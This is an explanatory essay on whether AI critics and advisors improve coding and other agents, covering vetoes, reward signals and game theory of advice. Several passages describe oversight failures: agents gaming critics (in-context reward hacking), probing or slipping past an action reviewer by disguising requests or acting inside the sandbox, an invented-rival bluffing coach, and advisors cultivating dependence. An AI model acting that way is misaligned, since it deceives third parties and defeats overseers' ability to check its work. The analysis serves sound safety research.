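# Whether AI critics and advisors improve other agents' decisions, and how their feedback can go wrong

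## What AI critics and advisors do

An AI critic is a model that assesses another AI model's work and identifies problems with it. An AI advisor recommends what the other model should do next. Many of the working examples come from programming. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can edit files and run commands. Its command-line version includes a second model called the "rubber duck agent", named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, Copilot drafts a plan or a change, and the second model reads it alongside the rest of the code and returns a list of problems, each with a severity and a suggested fix. Copilot then revises the work, or continues without revising it if it rejects the objections. In one case that GitHub reports, from the open-source project OpenLibrary, the critic found that a proposed scheduler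 would start and immediately exit without running any jobs, and that one of the scheduled tasks was an infinite loop.

This is an *advisory loop*, in which an agent acts, receives feedback, and acts again. The *agent* is the model that makes the decisions and acts on them, here Copilot's main model. The rubber duck is the *critic*. It can read files but cannot edit them, and the agent decides what to do with its comments. An *advisor* has a slightly different role. With the advisor tool in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), for example, a cheaper model consults a stronger one, the advisor, mid-task and gets back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. In practice the two roles overlap, since a critic that suggests a fix with every complaint is also giving advice. The *overseer* is the person or model responsible for judging whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. For Copilot,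 that is still the user.

GitHub picks a critic from a different model family, reasoning that a model reviewing its own work probably shares the blind spots that caused the mistake. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead uses the same underlying model to write and review code. They watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but admit that they have no clean way to measure this.

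AI criticism was first proposed as a way to supervise AI, and only later used to improve its work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries so that people checking them would find more of the flaws. Two papers from 2023 removed the human judge. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, with no extra training. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write itself a note after each failed attempt and read its notes before the next one. OpenAI returned to supervision with CriticGPT, which McAleese,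 Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained to find bugs for the contractors who grade ChatGPT's code. Companies then began offering critics and advisors in their products. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) announced a critic for Google's coding agent Jules, and *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) added another for plans that no person will check. Anthropic began selling its advisor tool in April 2026.

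### Four forms of feedback

Feedback can be text that the agent may ignore, a score for choosing among drafts, a veto, or a training signal. These forms differ in how much choice they leave the agent and in whether they change the agent. A model's parameters are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. A *frozen model* is one whose parameters stay fixed throughout an experiment.

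**Text.** Most of the critics above return text, which joins the material that the agent reads before it produces its next output. The parameters do not change. Madaan and colleagues write one round of feedback and revision as

$$fb_t = M(p_{fb} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ the task, $y_t$ the current draft, $fb_t$ the feedback on it, $p_{fb}$ and $p_{refine}$ the instructions for each step, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. $M$ is the same in every round and only its input grows. Put a different model in the first equation and the result is roughly GitHub's arrangement. Madaan and colleagues ask for feedback that is specific and actionable: if a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a slow loop, the comment should point to the loop and suggest the formula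 $N(N+1)/2$.

The word "critic" can mislead here because it has an older use in actor-critic reinforcement learning, where a critic's evaluations update the parameters of the model that acts. Korevec and colleagues compare this with Jules, where feedback affects only the current state and the next steps. An agent whose parameters are fixed can still behave quite differently after feedback. For example, the agent in Reflexion keeps its last few notes (usually one to three) in memory, so its fifth attempt at a task may be very different from its first.

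Text feedback is also easy to ignore. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, an agent continues without advice if its call to the advisor fails.

Some critics score an agent's attempts at a task, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a critic for coding agents in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained it on records of real work sessions to predict whether a session succeeded, along with 24 features such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, choosing the best of eight attempts by the critic's score beat choosing at random by 15.9 points on the subset of attempts they counted as rerankable.

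In this use, the agent does not need to see the score, and its parameters and behaviour do not change. The critic can only choose among attempts the agent has already made, so if all eight attempts are bad, it can at best pick the least bad one.

**A veto** stops an action from happening, so the agent cannot ignore it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has one by default on most of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier checks each command before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

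OpenAI's version attaches a reason to each refusal, so the agent gets text feedback as well as a veto. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which the reviewer considered 720 actions and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. A veto also leaves the agent's parameters unchanged, but it reveals where the boundary lies, which the agent could use to look for a way around it. Partly for that reason, OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials.

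Feedback used as a **training signal** is the only form that changes the agent's parameters. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the task succeeded, such as whether a program passed its tests. A critic can supply the reward when no such test exists. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, people rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the main model using its predictions as rewards. McAleese and colleagues used the same method to train a critic, CriticGPT, with contractors rating its critiques.

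A single critic can be used in more than one way. Wang and colleagues used their critic's scores to rank drafts, which leaves the agent unchanged, and also to select past sessions as training examples for an agent, which affects its parameters.

### Reward hacking

Training a model against a score can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model scores well on the measure but fails at what the measure stands for. Saunders and colleagues describe the case that worries people most: if an evaluator does not check a model's answers carefully, the model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever the evaluator approves of and does not penalize flaws the evaluator misses.

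Wang and colleagues define "code survival" as the fraction of the lines written in a session that remain in the final merged version. It is a sensible proxy for code quality, since people tend to throw out bad code. But lines can also survive because nobody got round to deleting them, and training an agent hard on survival would reward those lines as much as good ones. Trębacz and colleagues raise a related worry about using one checker for everything. A checker for training should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, but a reviewer that developers work with has to avoid them. A coding model that over-optimises to satisfy the training checker may write cautious, stylised code that annoys its users.

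An agent whose parameters are frozen can do something similar within a single conversation. The loop that Korevec and colleagues describe ends when the critic flags no further issues. An agent can reach that point by fixing the code, or by rewriting it so that the fault remains but the critic no longer detects it. An agent that drifts towards the second approach over several rounds is engaging in *in-context reward hacking*.

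### When there are later rounds

Many decisions involve another party who will remember them. The standard model for these is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each round. The table lists A's points first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **A defects** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

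In a single round, A does better by defecting whatever B does. A gets 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. An advisor who cares only about A's points in that one round should recommend defection.

Now suppose they play ten rounds, which makes it a *repeated game*, and B plays "tit for tat": cooperate in the first round, then copy A's previous move. If A always cooperates, A gets 30 points. If A always defects, A gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Even a single early defection slightly lowers A's total, because defecting once and then cooperating brings 5, then 0, then eight rounds of 3, for a total of 29. In the last round, though, A can safely defect and take the 5, because B has no chance to respond.

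That exception disappears if there is no known last round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and B never cooperates again once A has defected. A's expected total is then $3/(1-\delta)$ from always cooperating and $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ from always defecting, so A does at least as well by cooperating whenever $\delta \geq 1/2$.

The advice to defect therefore gains A two points now but, if A keeps following it, loses A sixteen over the ten rounds. Anyone who graded it on the first round alone would call it good advice. The advice also affects what B does next. This is an example of *shaping*, which means changing how another agent will behave after the current decision. The advisor can shape A too, for example by leaving A in the habit of defecting or of asking for advice before every move.

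If A promises to cooperate next time, the promise is *cheap talk*, because A gives up nothing by making it and B cannot verify or enforce it. Advice in such a game is often cheap talk too, so an agent that receives it needs *vigilance*, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice.

Repeating a game does not always change the best way to play it. Debate is zero-sum, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss, and Irving and colleagues point out that playing many debates in a row leaves optimal play unchanged. Repetition can matter in the prisoner's dilemma because the players can gain together, so each has something to lose by provoking the other.

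### Three questions about a loop

To evaluate an AI critic or advisor, we can ask whether the agent makes better decisions, whether the arrangement counts as oversight, and whether the feedback changes the critic or the agent in ways nobody intended. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that negotiates prices with suppliers, and gives it a second model as a coach. The coach finds that the agent concedes too early, and that mentioning a cheaper rival, real or not, usually brings the price down. The agent takes the advice and gets better deals, so by the company's measure its decisions have improved. But the agent is being coached without oversight, because nobody responsible has considered whether inventing rivals is acceptable, and the coach, whose job is to win, has no reason to raise the question. The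 coaching also has two effects the company didn't ask for. Some suppliers have caught the bluff and stopped believing anything the agent tells them, and the agent's saved notes now list bluffing as normal practice. If the company replaced the coach with a reviewer that blocked false statements, it might well get better oversight but worse deals.

Whether decisions improve is the easiest of these to test, at least in principle, by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the feedback. The comparison has to count both harm and help. The *recovery rate* is the share of runs that would have failed but succeed with feedback, and the *disruption rate* is the share that would have succeeded but fail with it. If a critic turns ten runs in a hundred from failure to success and twelve from success to failure, it has made the agent worse, even if its comments sound sensible.

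Oversight has a different goal, which is to let whoever is responsible for the agent tell whether its behaviour is acceptable and do something about it. CriticGPT's comments, for example, went to human contractors rather than back to ChatGPT for another try, so they could help the overseer without improving the answer. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to keep oversight possible when people can no longer check an AI system's work directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, observe that studies of these methods have mostly tested whether a judge reaches the right verdict on an answer, and much less often whether the judge found the actual error. A judge who rejects a bad proof for the wrong reason is scored as correct on the usual test, but may well accept the next bad proof.

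Even a reviewer with veto power provides only partial oversight. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the agent because an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. But their reviewer sees only the actions that the agent asks to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without approval. An agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

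## Theory: when advice from another agent should help

There are three main arguments for giving an agent a critic or an advisor. Checking work can be easier than doing it, a second model may know or notice something the agent missed, and an agent can ignore any advice it doesn't want. Each argument is sound under certain assumptions, but current models violate at least one of them in every case. None of the arguments covers an advisor whose goals differ from the agent's, which requires game theory.

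### Checking can be easier than doing

Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, but solving one can take half an hour because the solver has to search through many possible grids. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), this search is the whole difference between the two tasks, because anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one. Whether some method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question in computer science. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap between checking and solving to human memory, where recognising something is easier than recalling it.

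If models have the same gap, a critic could find mistakes in the work of an agent as capable as itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for this. Three models wrote solutions to hard maths problems and then graded their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly, as judged by human annotators, than it had got right when writing the solution. That is fairly easy to achieve, though, because a model that got 20% of its steps right would grade 80% correctly if it marked every step wrong without reading any.

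The sudoku argument also assumes that the checker has an exact test. No such test exists for whether a program does what its user needed, so a critic has to estimate this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart that the same author model had written for the same request. Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No reviewer told the two versions apart in more than 19% of the pairs. The wrong code rested on a false assumption, which is probably harder to spot than an ordinary bug, so reviewers may do better on everyday mistakes.

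Long tasks also seem hard to check. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six frontier models had to find the point where an agent's run went wrong. On software engineering, the two open-weight models found the exact point in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases. Even when asked only whether a run had failed, models either raised too many false alarms or missed too many failures.

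It matters which of these errors a critic makes. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its tasks without help. A critic objects to a share $s$ of the failed attempts and a share $f$ of the successful ones. After an objection, the agent repairs a failed attempt with probability $r$ and spoils a successful one with probability $d$. The critic then changes the success rate by

$$(1-p)\,s\,r \;-\; p\,f\,d$$

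where the first term is the recovery rate and the second is the disruption rate. Take a critic with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, and an agent with $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.25$. If the agent succeeds half the time on its own, the critic recovers 20 runs in a hundred and disrupts 5, a gain of 15 points. If the agent already succeeds 90% of the time, the same critic recovers 4 runs and disrupts 9, a loss of 5 points. The break-even point is an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. So a critic can be well worth having for a weak agent and harmful to a strong one, without becoming any less accurate.

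### A second model may notice something different

If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, and their misses are independent, only 9% of bugs get past both. If they miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing. How much a second model helps therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among three wrong options. The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of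 the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Averaging three forecasts with errors of the same typical size reduces the variance of the error by about 53% when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77.

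Still, a different model does add something. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also measured the share of two reviews' combined findings that appeared in both. This overlap was 52.2% for two reviews by the same model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The result gives some support to GitHub's choice of a critic from another model family, but it also suggests that running the same reviewer twice would find a good deal that one review misses.

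Having different information in the room is not enough, because the agent also has to move towards the better answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied models that see each other's answers and then revise their own. They treat an agent's belief as a tally. Say the tally has three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears from an equally good peer and adds the peer's answer to the tally. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and it falls to 3/6. On average it is

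$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a *martingale*: its expected next value equals its present value, however many rounds the discussion lasts.

Choi and colleagues also tested this with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, while the group averaged 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. A majority vote with no debate averaged 76.9%. Most of voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discussion added little to voting, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

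The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. But a critic usually gives a reason, and a good reason may be more persuasive than a bad one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this possibility to the model and shows that the agent's belief in the right answer then rises on average. In the example above, suppose that the agent always accepts the peer's answer when it is right, but rejects it half the time when it is wrong, leaving its tally unchanged. Its expected accuracy then rises from 60% to 62% in one round. The peer is no more knowledgeable than before, so all of the gain comes from the agent rejecting some of the peer's wrong answers.

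### An agent can ignore advice

An agent that has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $\omega$ can expect at best $\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)]$, where $u$ is its payoff. If it first receives a message $m$, it can expect

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega) \mid m]\big] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)]$$

The left side is never smaller, because the agent can always ignore the message and take the action it would have taken without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the difference between the two sides as the value of the information. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a version of the proof for an agent that takes a sequence of actions.

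The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that one source of information is at least as good as another for every ideal decision-maker, whatever its goal and prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. So if one critic reports everything another does and more, the first is at least as good a choice for an ideal decision-maker.

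This only works if the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more information can hurt an agent that follows some other rule if and only if the agent's expected loss is not a concave function of its beliefs. An ideal agent's expected loss is always concave, so splitting one vague belief into several sharper ones never raises its average loss.

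For example, suppose that shipping a bug costs 1 and rewriting the code costs 0.5. The agent should rewrite only if it thinks a bug is more than 50% likely, but this agent is nervous and rewrites at anything above 10%. Before review it puts the chance of a bug at 8%, so it ships and expects to lose 0.08. Now add an accurate review, which raises the chance to 20% a third of the time and lowers it to 2% otherwise. The agent rewrites in the first case and ships in the second, for an expected loss of

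$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.02) = 0.18$$

The review was honest and informative, but it more than doubled the agent's loss. An ideal agent would have shipped in both cases and lost 0.08. Models that revise in response to any plausible objection are much like the nervous agent.

The guarantee also covers only one decision-maker acting alone. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that traders can be worse off if they learn the outcome before they trade. For example, two homeowners who don't know whose house will burn down can agree to insure each other by sharing the loss. If an advisor tells them both whose house it will be first, the one whose house is safe has no reason to agree.

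### Shared goals: a mediator in the game of chicken

An advisor can sometimes help several agents at once by controlling what each one knows. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must either yield or dare, which means to keep going. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6 / 6 | 2 / 7 |
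| **A dares** | 7 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Each driver prefers to dare if the other yields, and to yield if the other dares. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which one driver always dares and the other always yields, and a symmetric one in which both choose at random. To find the symmetric one, let $q$ be the probability that the other driver dares. The average payoff is then $6 - 4q$ for yielding and $7 - 7q$ for daring. The two are equal at $q = 1/3$, where each driver gets about 4.67 on average and the cars crash one time in nine.

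Now a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. Both drivers know these probabilities.

If A hears "dare", A knows that B has heard "yield". Daring gives A 7 and yielding would give 6, so A obeys. If A hears "yield", B is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Yielding gives A $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$ on average and daring would give $(7 + 0)/2 = 3.5$, so A obeys. The same reasoning applies to B. Each driver averages $(6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5$, which is more than 4.67, and the cars never crash.

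This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defines as a set of suggestions that no player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. The mediator has no power over the drivers and knows nothing about the road that they don't, so it helps only by coordinating them. It has to advise each driver privately, because sharing everything with both would ruin the arrangement. If it announced "both yield", each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would dare.

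A should follow an instruction to dare even if the other driver sometimes dares after being told to yield, as long as this happens less than a third of the time. The mediator could raise the average payoff to 5.25 by picking "both yield" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. But an agent told to yield would then expect exactly the same payoff, about 4.67, from yielding or daring, so even slight doubt about the mediator or the other driver could lead it to disobey.

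Aumann shows that players end up in a correlated equilibrium if they share the same prior beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff. AI agents from different developers may satisfy neither condition. A mediator's advice also can't improve the outcome of every game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a player always gets a higher payoff by defecting, so they have no reason to follow a suggestion to cooperate.

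### Differing goals: how much a biased advisor can say

In the game of Chicken, the mediator had to care about both drivers or about neither. Many advisors have their own stake in the decision. Suppose an advisor knows how much computing capacity a company needs next month, and the company's purchasing agent does not. The agent wants to buy the right amount, but the advisor would like it to buy a little more. How much can the advisor credibly tell the agent?

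Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, answered this question for cheap talk. In the simplest version of their model, the true need $\omega$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The advisor sees $\omega$ and sends a message, and the agent then picks an amount $a$. The agent loses $(a - \omega)^2$ and the advisor loses $(a - \omega - b)^2$, so the advisor's ideal amount is higher than the agent's by the bias $b$.

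Honest reports of the exact need can't last, because if the agent believed every number, the advisor would overstate the need by $b$. The agent would learn to subtract $b$, and the advisor would then overstate by more. The two can instead settle on vaguer reports, where the advisor says only which of several intervals the need falls in and the agent buys the midpoint of that interval.

The boundaries have to sit where the advisor has no reason to lie. Call them $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$, and let $a_j = (t_{j-1} + t_j)/2$ be the amount that the agent buys for interval $j$. If the need is exactly $t_j$, the advisor must be indifferent between the intervals on either side, so its ideal amount has to be halfway between the two purchases:

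$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2} = \frac{t_{j-1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}}{4}$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. The advisor can be fairly precise about small needs, where a claim works against its own bias, but only vague about large ones. The lengths have to add up to 1, which fixes the first:

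$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

This must be positive, and that limits the number of intervals.

If $b = 0.12$ and there are two intervals, the first has length $\ell_1 = (1 - 0.48)/2 = 0.26$ and the second has length $0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74$. With three intervals, $\ell_1$ would be negative, so the advisor can convey at most two. The agent buys 0.13 after hearing "low" and 0.63 after hearing "high". At the boundary of 0.26, the advisor's ideal is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, and the advisor can't credibly say anything.

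Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who found that language models in the advisor's role reveal much more than this theory predicts, give the average losses for the same case:

| | Agent's loss | Advisor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full honesty | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| No information | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

The vague advice still removes more than half of the agent's loss. Both the agent and the advisor would do better if the advisor were fully honest, but that isn't possible because the advisor can't promise not to exaggerate once it has seen the number.

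A gullible agent does better here than a careful one. If the agent took every number at face value, the advisor would overstate by 0.12 and the agent would lose about 0.014 on average, less than half of what it loses with two intervals. This only holds when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.5, a gullible agent would do worse than one with no advisor. Whether the agent should be suspicious therefore depends on how far its goals are from the advisor's, which it may not know.

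Crawford and Sobel found that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. That result, like the example, assumes that the agent cannot check the message. But an agent can check much of what critics say about code. If a critic points to an infinite loop, for instance, the agent can run the program and see. The theory applies better to advice about strategy, or about facts that only the advisor can access.

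### Advisors that learn from reward

Crawford and Sobel's advisor reasons perfectly about how the agent will interpret its message. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace that advisor with a simple learning program. The program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every combination of state and message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state, but sometimes tries another at random. It then adjusts the estimate for the message it sent based on the payoff it receives. The agent knows how the program currently chooses messages and always responds optimally.

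When the program and the agent have the same goal, useful advice emerges even if the messages mean nothing at first. Suppose that by chance the program sends one message slightly more often when the state is high. The agent responds to that message with a slightly higher action, which works better in high states, so the program sends it there more often and the message becomes a clearer sign of a high state. With 21 possible states, Calvano and colleagues prove that any stable outcome gives at least about 98% of the benefit of full information. In 1,000 simulations that began with meaningless messages, the figure was between 98.0% and 99.5%.

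It never reached 100%, because the program sometimes experiments with random messages. Any message might be one of these trials, so the agent treats them all with a little caution and stays closer to the middle than the message suggests. The program then learns to exaggerate to compensate, and extreme states end up sharing messages. A small amount of distrust can therefore produce exaggeration even between parties who want exactly the same thing.

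If the advisor is biased, the meanings of the messages never stabilize. The advisor learns to use the message for a slightly higher state, the agent learns to discount it, and the advisor switches to another. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared messages, while the meanings of the messages for lower states kept rotating. Surprisingly, both sides got higher average payoffs than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows, because the changing messages still revealed more than two or three fixed intervals would.

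I would not take much comfort from this for current AI systems.

The result depends on the agent always knowing the advisor's habits and adjusting to them at once. A frozen model can only adjust within a conversation, if it adjusts at all. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that an agent that adapts more slowly than its advisor would get less informative advice, and that communication might collapse. They also found that if the program reduces its random experiments very slowly, it nearly always reaches full honesty when goals are shared, but its payoff gets worse when they are not. A designer who isn't sure whether the advisor is biased therefore has no setting that is best in both cases.

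### Advice against an opponent who learns

Honest advice can still be wrong, and an agent in a repeated game may lose a lot of payoff finding out. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays many rounds against an opponent who adapts. The opponent is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that its average payoff over a long game is at least about as good as any single fixed action would have earned. The agent aims for the *Stackelberg strategy*, the best strategy to commit to if the opponent will respond to it optimally. The advice is either a simulator that predicts the opponent's moves or an estimate of the opponent's payoffs.

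Good advice can greatly reduce the number of rounds an agent needs. In some games, and against some common types of learner, an agent without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of available actions. With an accurate simulator, the number grows only polynomially, even counting the rounds played against the simulator. For 20 actions, for example, $2^{20}$ is about a million, while $20^2$ is 400.

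Advice is harder to use when the agent doesn't know whether it is accurate. Ideally, the agent would do nearly as well as the Stackelberg strategy when the advice is good and fall back on no-regret play when it is bad. Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both outcomes in every game against every no-regret opponent. The agent also can't always check the advice first. In some games, confirming that a recommended strategy is close to the best one takes as much interaction as finding the best one unaided, whereas a sudoku solution is easier to check than to find.

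Games with two actions per player are an exception, at least against opponents who adapt quickly enough. A strategy in these games is a single number, the probability of choosing the first action. The agent can play slightly above and slightly below the recommended number and see whether the opponent's response changes. If it does, the best strategy must be close. With more actions, there are too many directions in which to vary the strategy to test them all.

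For larger games, Handina and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. Against opponents who have low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of the game, the agent can try the advice, check the results and do at least as well as in some approximate equilibrium of ordinary learning. In a simulation of park rangers and poachers, their algorithm benefited from correct advice and switched to safer play when the advice was wrong. However, the opponent learns from the rounds in which the agent tries the advice, and this changes how it plays afterward, so the agent can't simply return to the game it was playing before.

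### Paying an advisor for being needed

An advisor's reward can also create a conflict of interest. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever a student gets hired. Without letters, the recruiter hires nobody, because hiring a random student would lose 1/3 on average. With honest letters, the recruiter hires only the strong students, and both sides gain an average of 1/3 per student.

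The professor can do better by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the recommended students are then strong, so the recruiter just breaks even and is willing to hire them. The professor's expected payoff rises to 2/3, and the recruiter's falls to 0, the same as without any letters. When Sreenivas and Larson had two learning programs play this game, the programs came close to that result, averaging 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter.

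In general, an advisor of this kind has to be truthful just often enough that the agent still prefers to listen. Let $U_0$ be what the agent earns without advice, $V_R$ what it earns by following advice that is best for itself, and $V_S$ what it earns by following advice that is best for the advisor. The advisor must give the agent's best advice at least a share

$$p_{\min} = \frac{U_0 - V_S}{V_R - V_S}$$

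of the time. Say $V_R = 80$ and $V_S = 40$. If the agent can earn 70 alone, the advisor has to serve the agent's interests 75% of the time. If the agent can earn only 50 alone, 25% is enough. Sreenivas and Larson also let the advisor charge for its information, and it learned to charge more when the agent could see less for itself.

In this model, the advisor can't change how well the agent performs without advice. Real advisors often can, if the agent keeps notes or continues to train. The worse such an agent performs without advice, the less truthful its advisor needs to be and the more the advisor can charge.

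The same problem can arise with an advisor that never gives bad advice. Suppose a company pays an advisor, or trains one, according to the gap between the agent's success rate with advice and without it. This seems like a sensible reward, since it gives the advisor no credit for what the agent could already do. The advisor can either teach the agent general methods or hand over answers. Here are some invented results after a few months:

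| | With advice | Without advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Handing over answers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Handing over answers earns the advisor four times the reward but leaves the agent worse off in both columns. The gap between the advised and unadvised scores grows by one point whether the advisor raises the advised score by a point or lets the unadvised score drop by a point, and letting it drop may well be easier. As with reward hacking in general, the advisor doesn't need to plan this.

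The gap between the advised and unadvised scores equals the recovery rate minus the disruption rate, so researchers should measure it to find out whether a critic helps. It is also a safe reward when the agent is frozen and keeps no notes between tasks, because the unadvised score can't change and the advisor can widen the gap only by giving better advice. The advisor can gain from making the agent dependent when advice changes the agent, the company keeps remeasuring the unadvised score, and the advisor's training covers a long enough period for the change to affect its reward. An advisor rewarded for one decision at a time has much less to gain from dependence.

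Customers may not notice that they should switch to the advisor that teaches. A customer who tests an agent with and without its current advisor sees a 20-point drop when the advisor is removed, and may conclude that the advisor is excellent. To see the problem, the customer would need to know how the agent would have done with a different advisor, or how it did before it had one.

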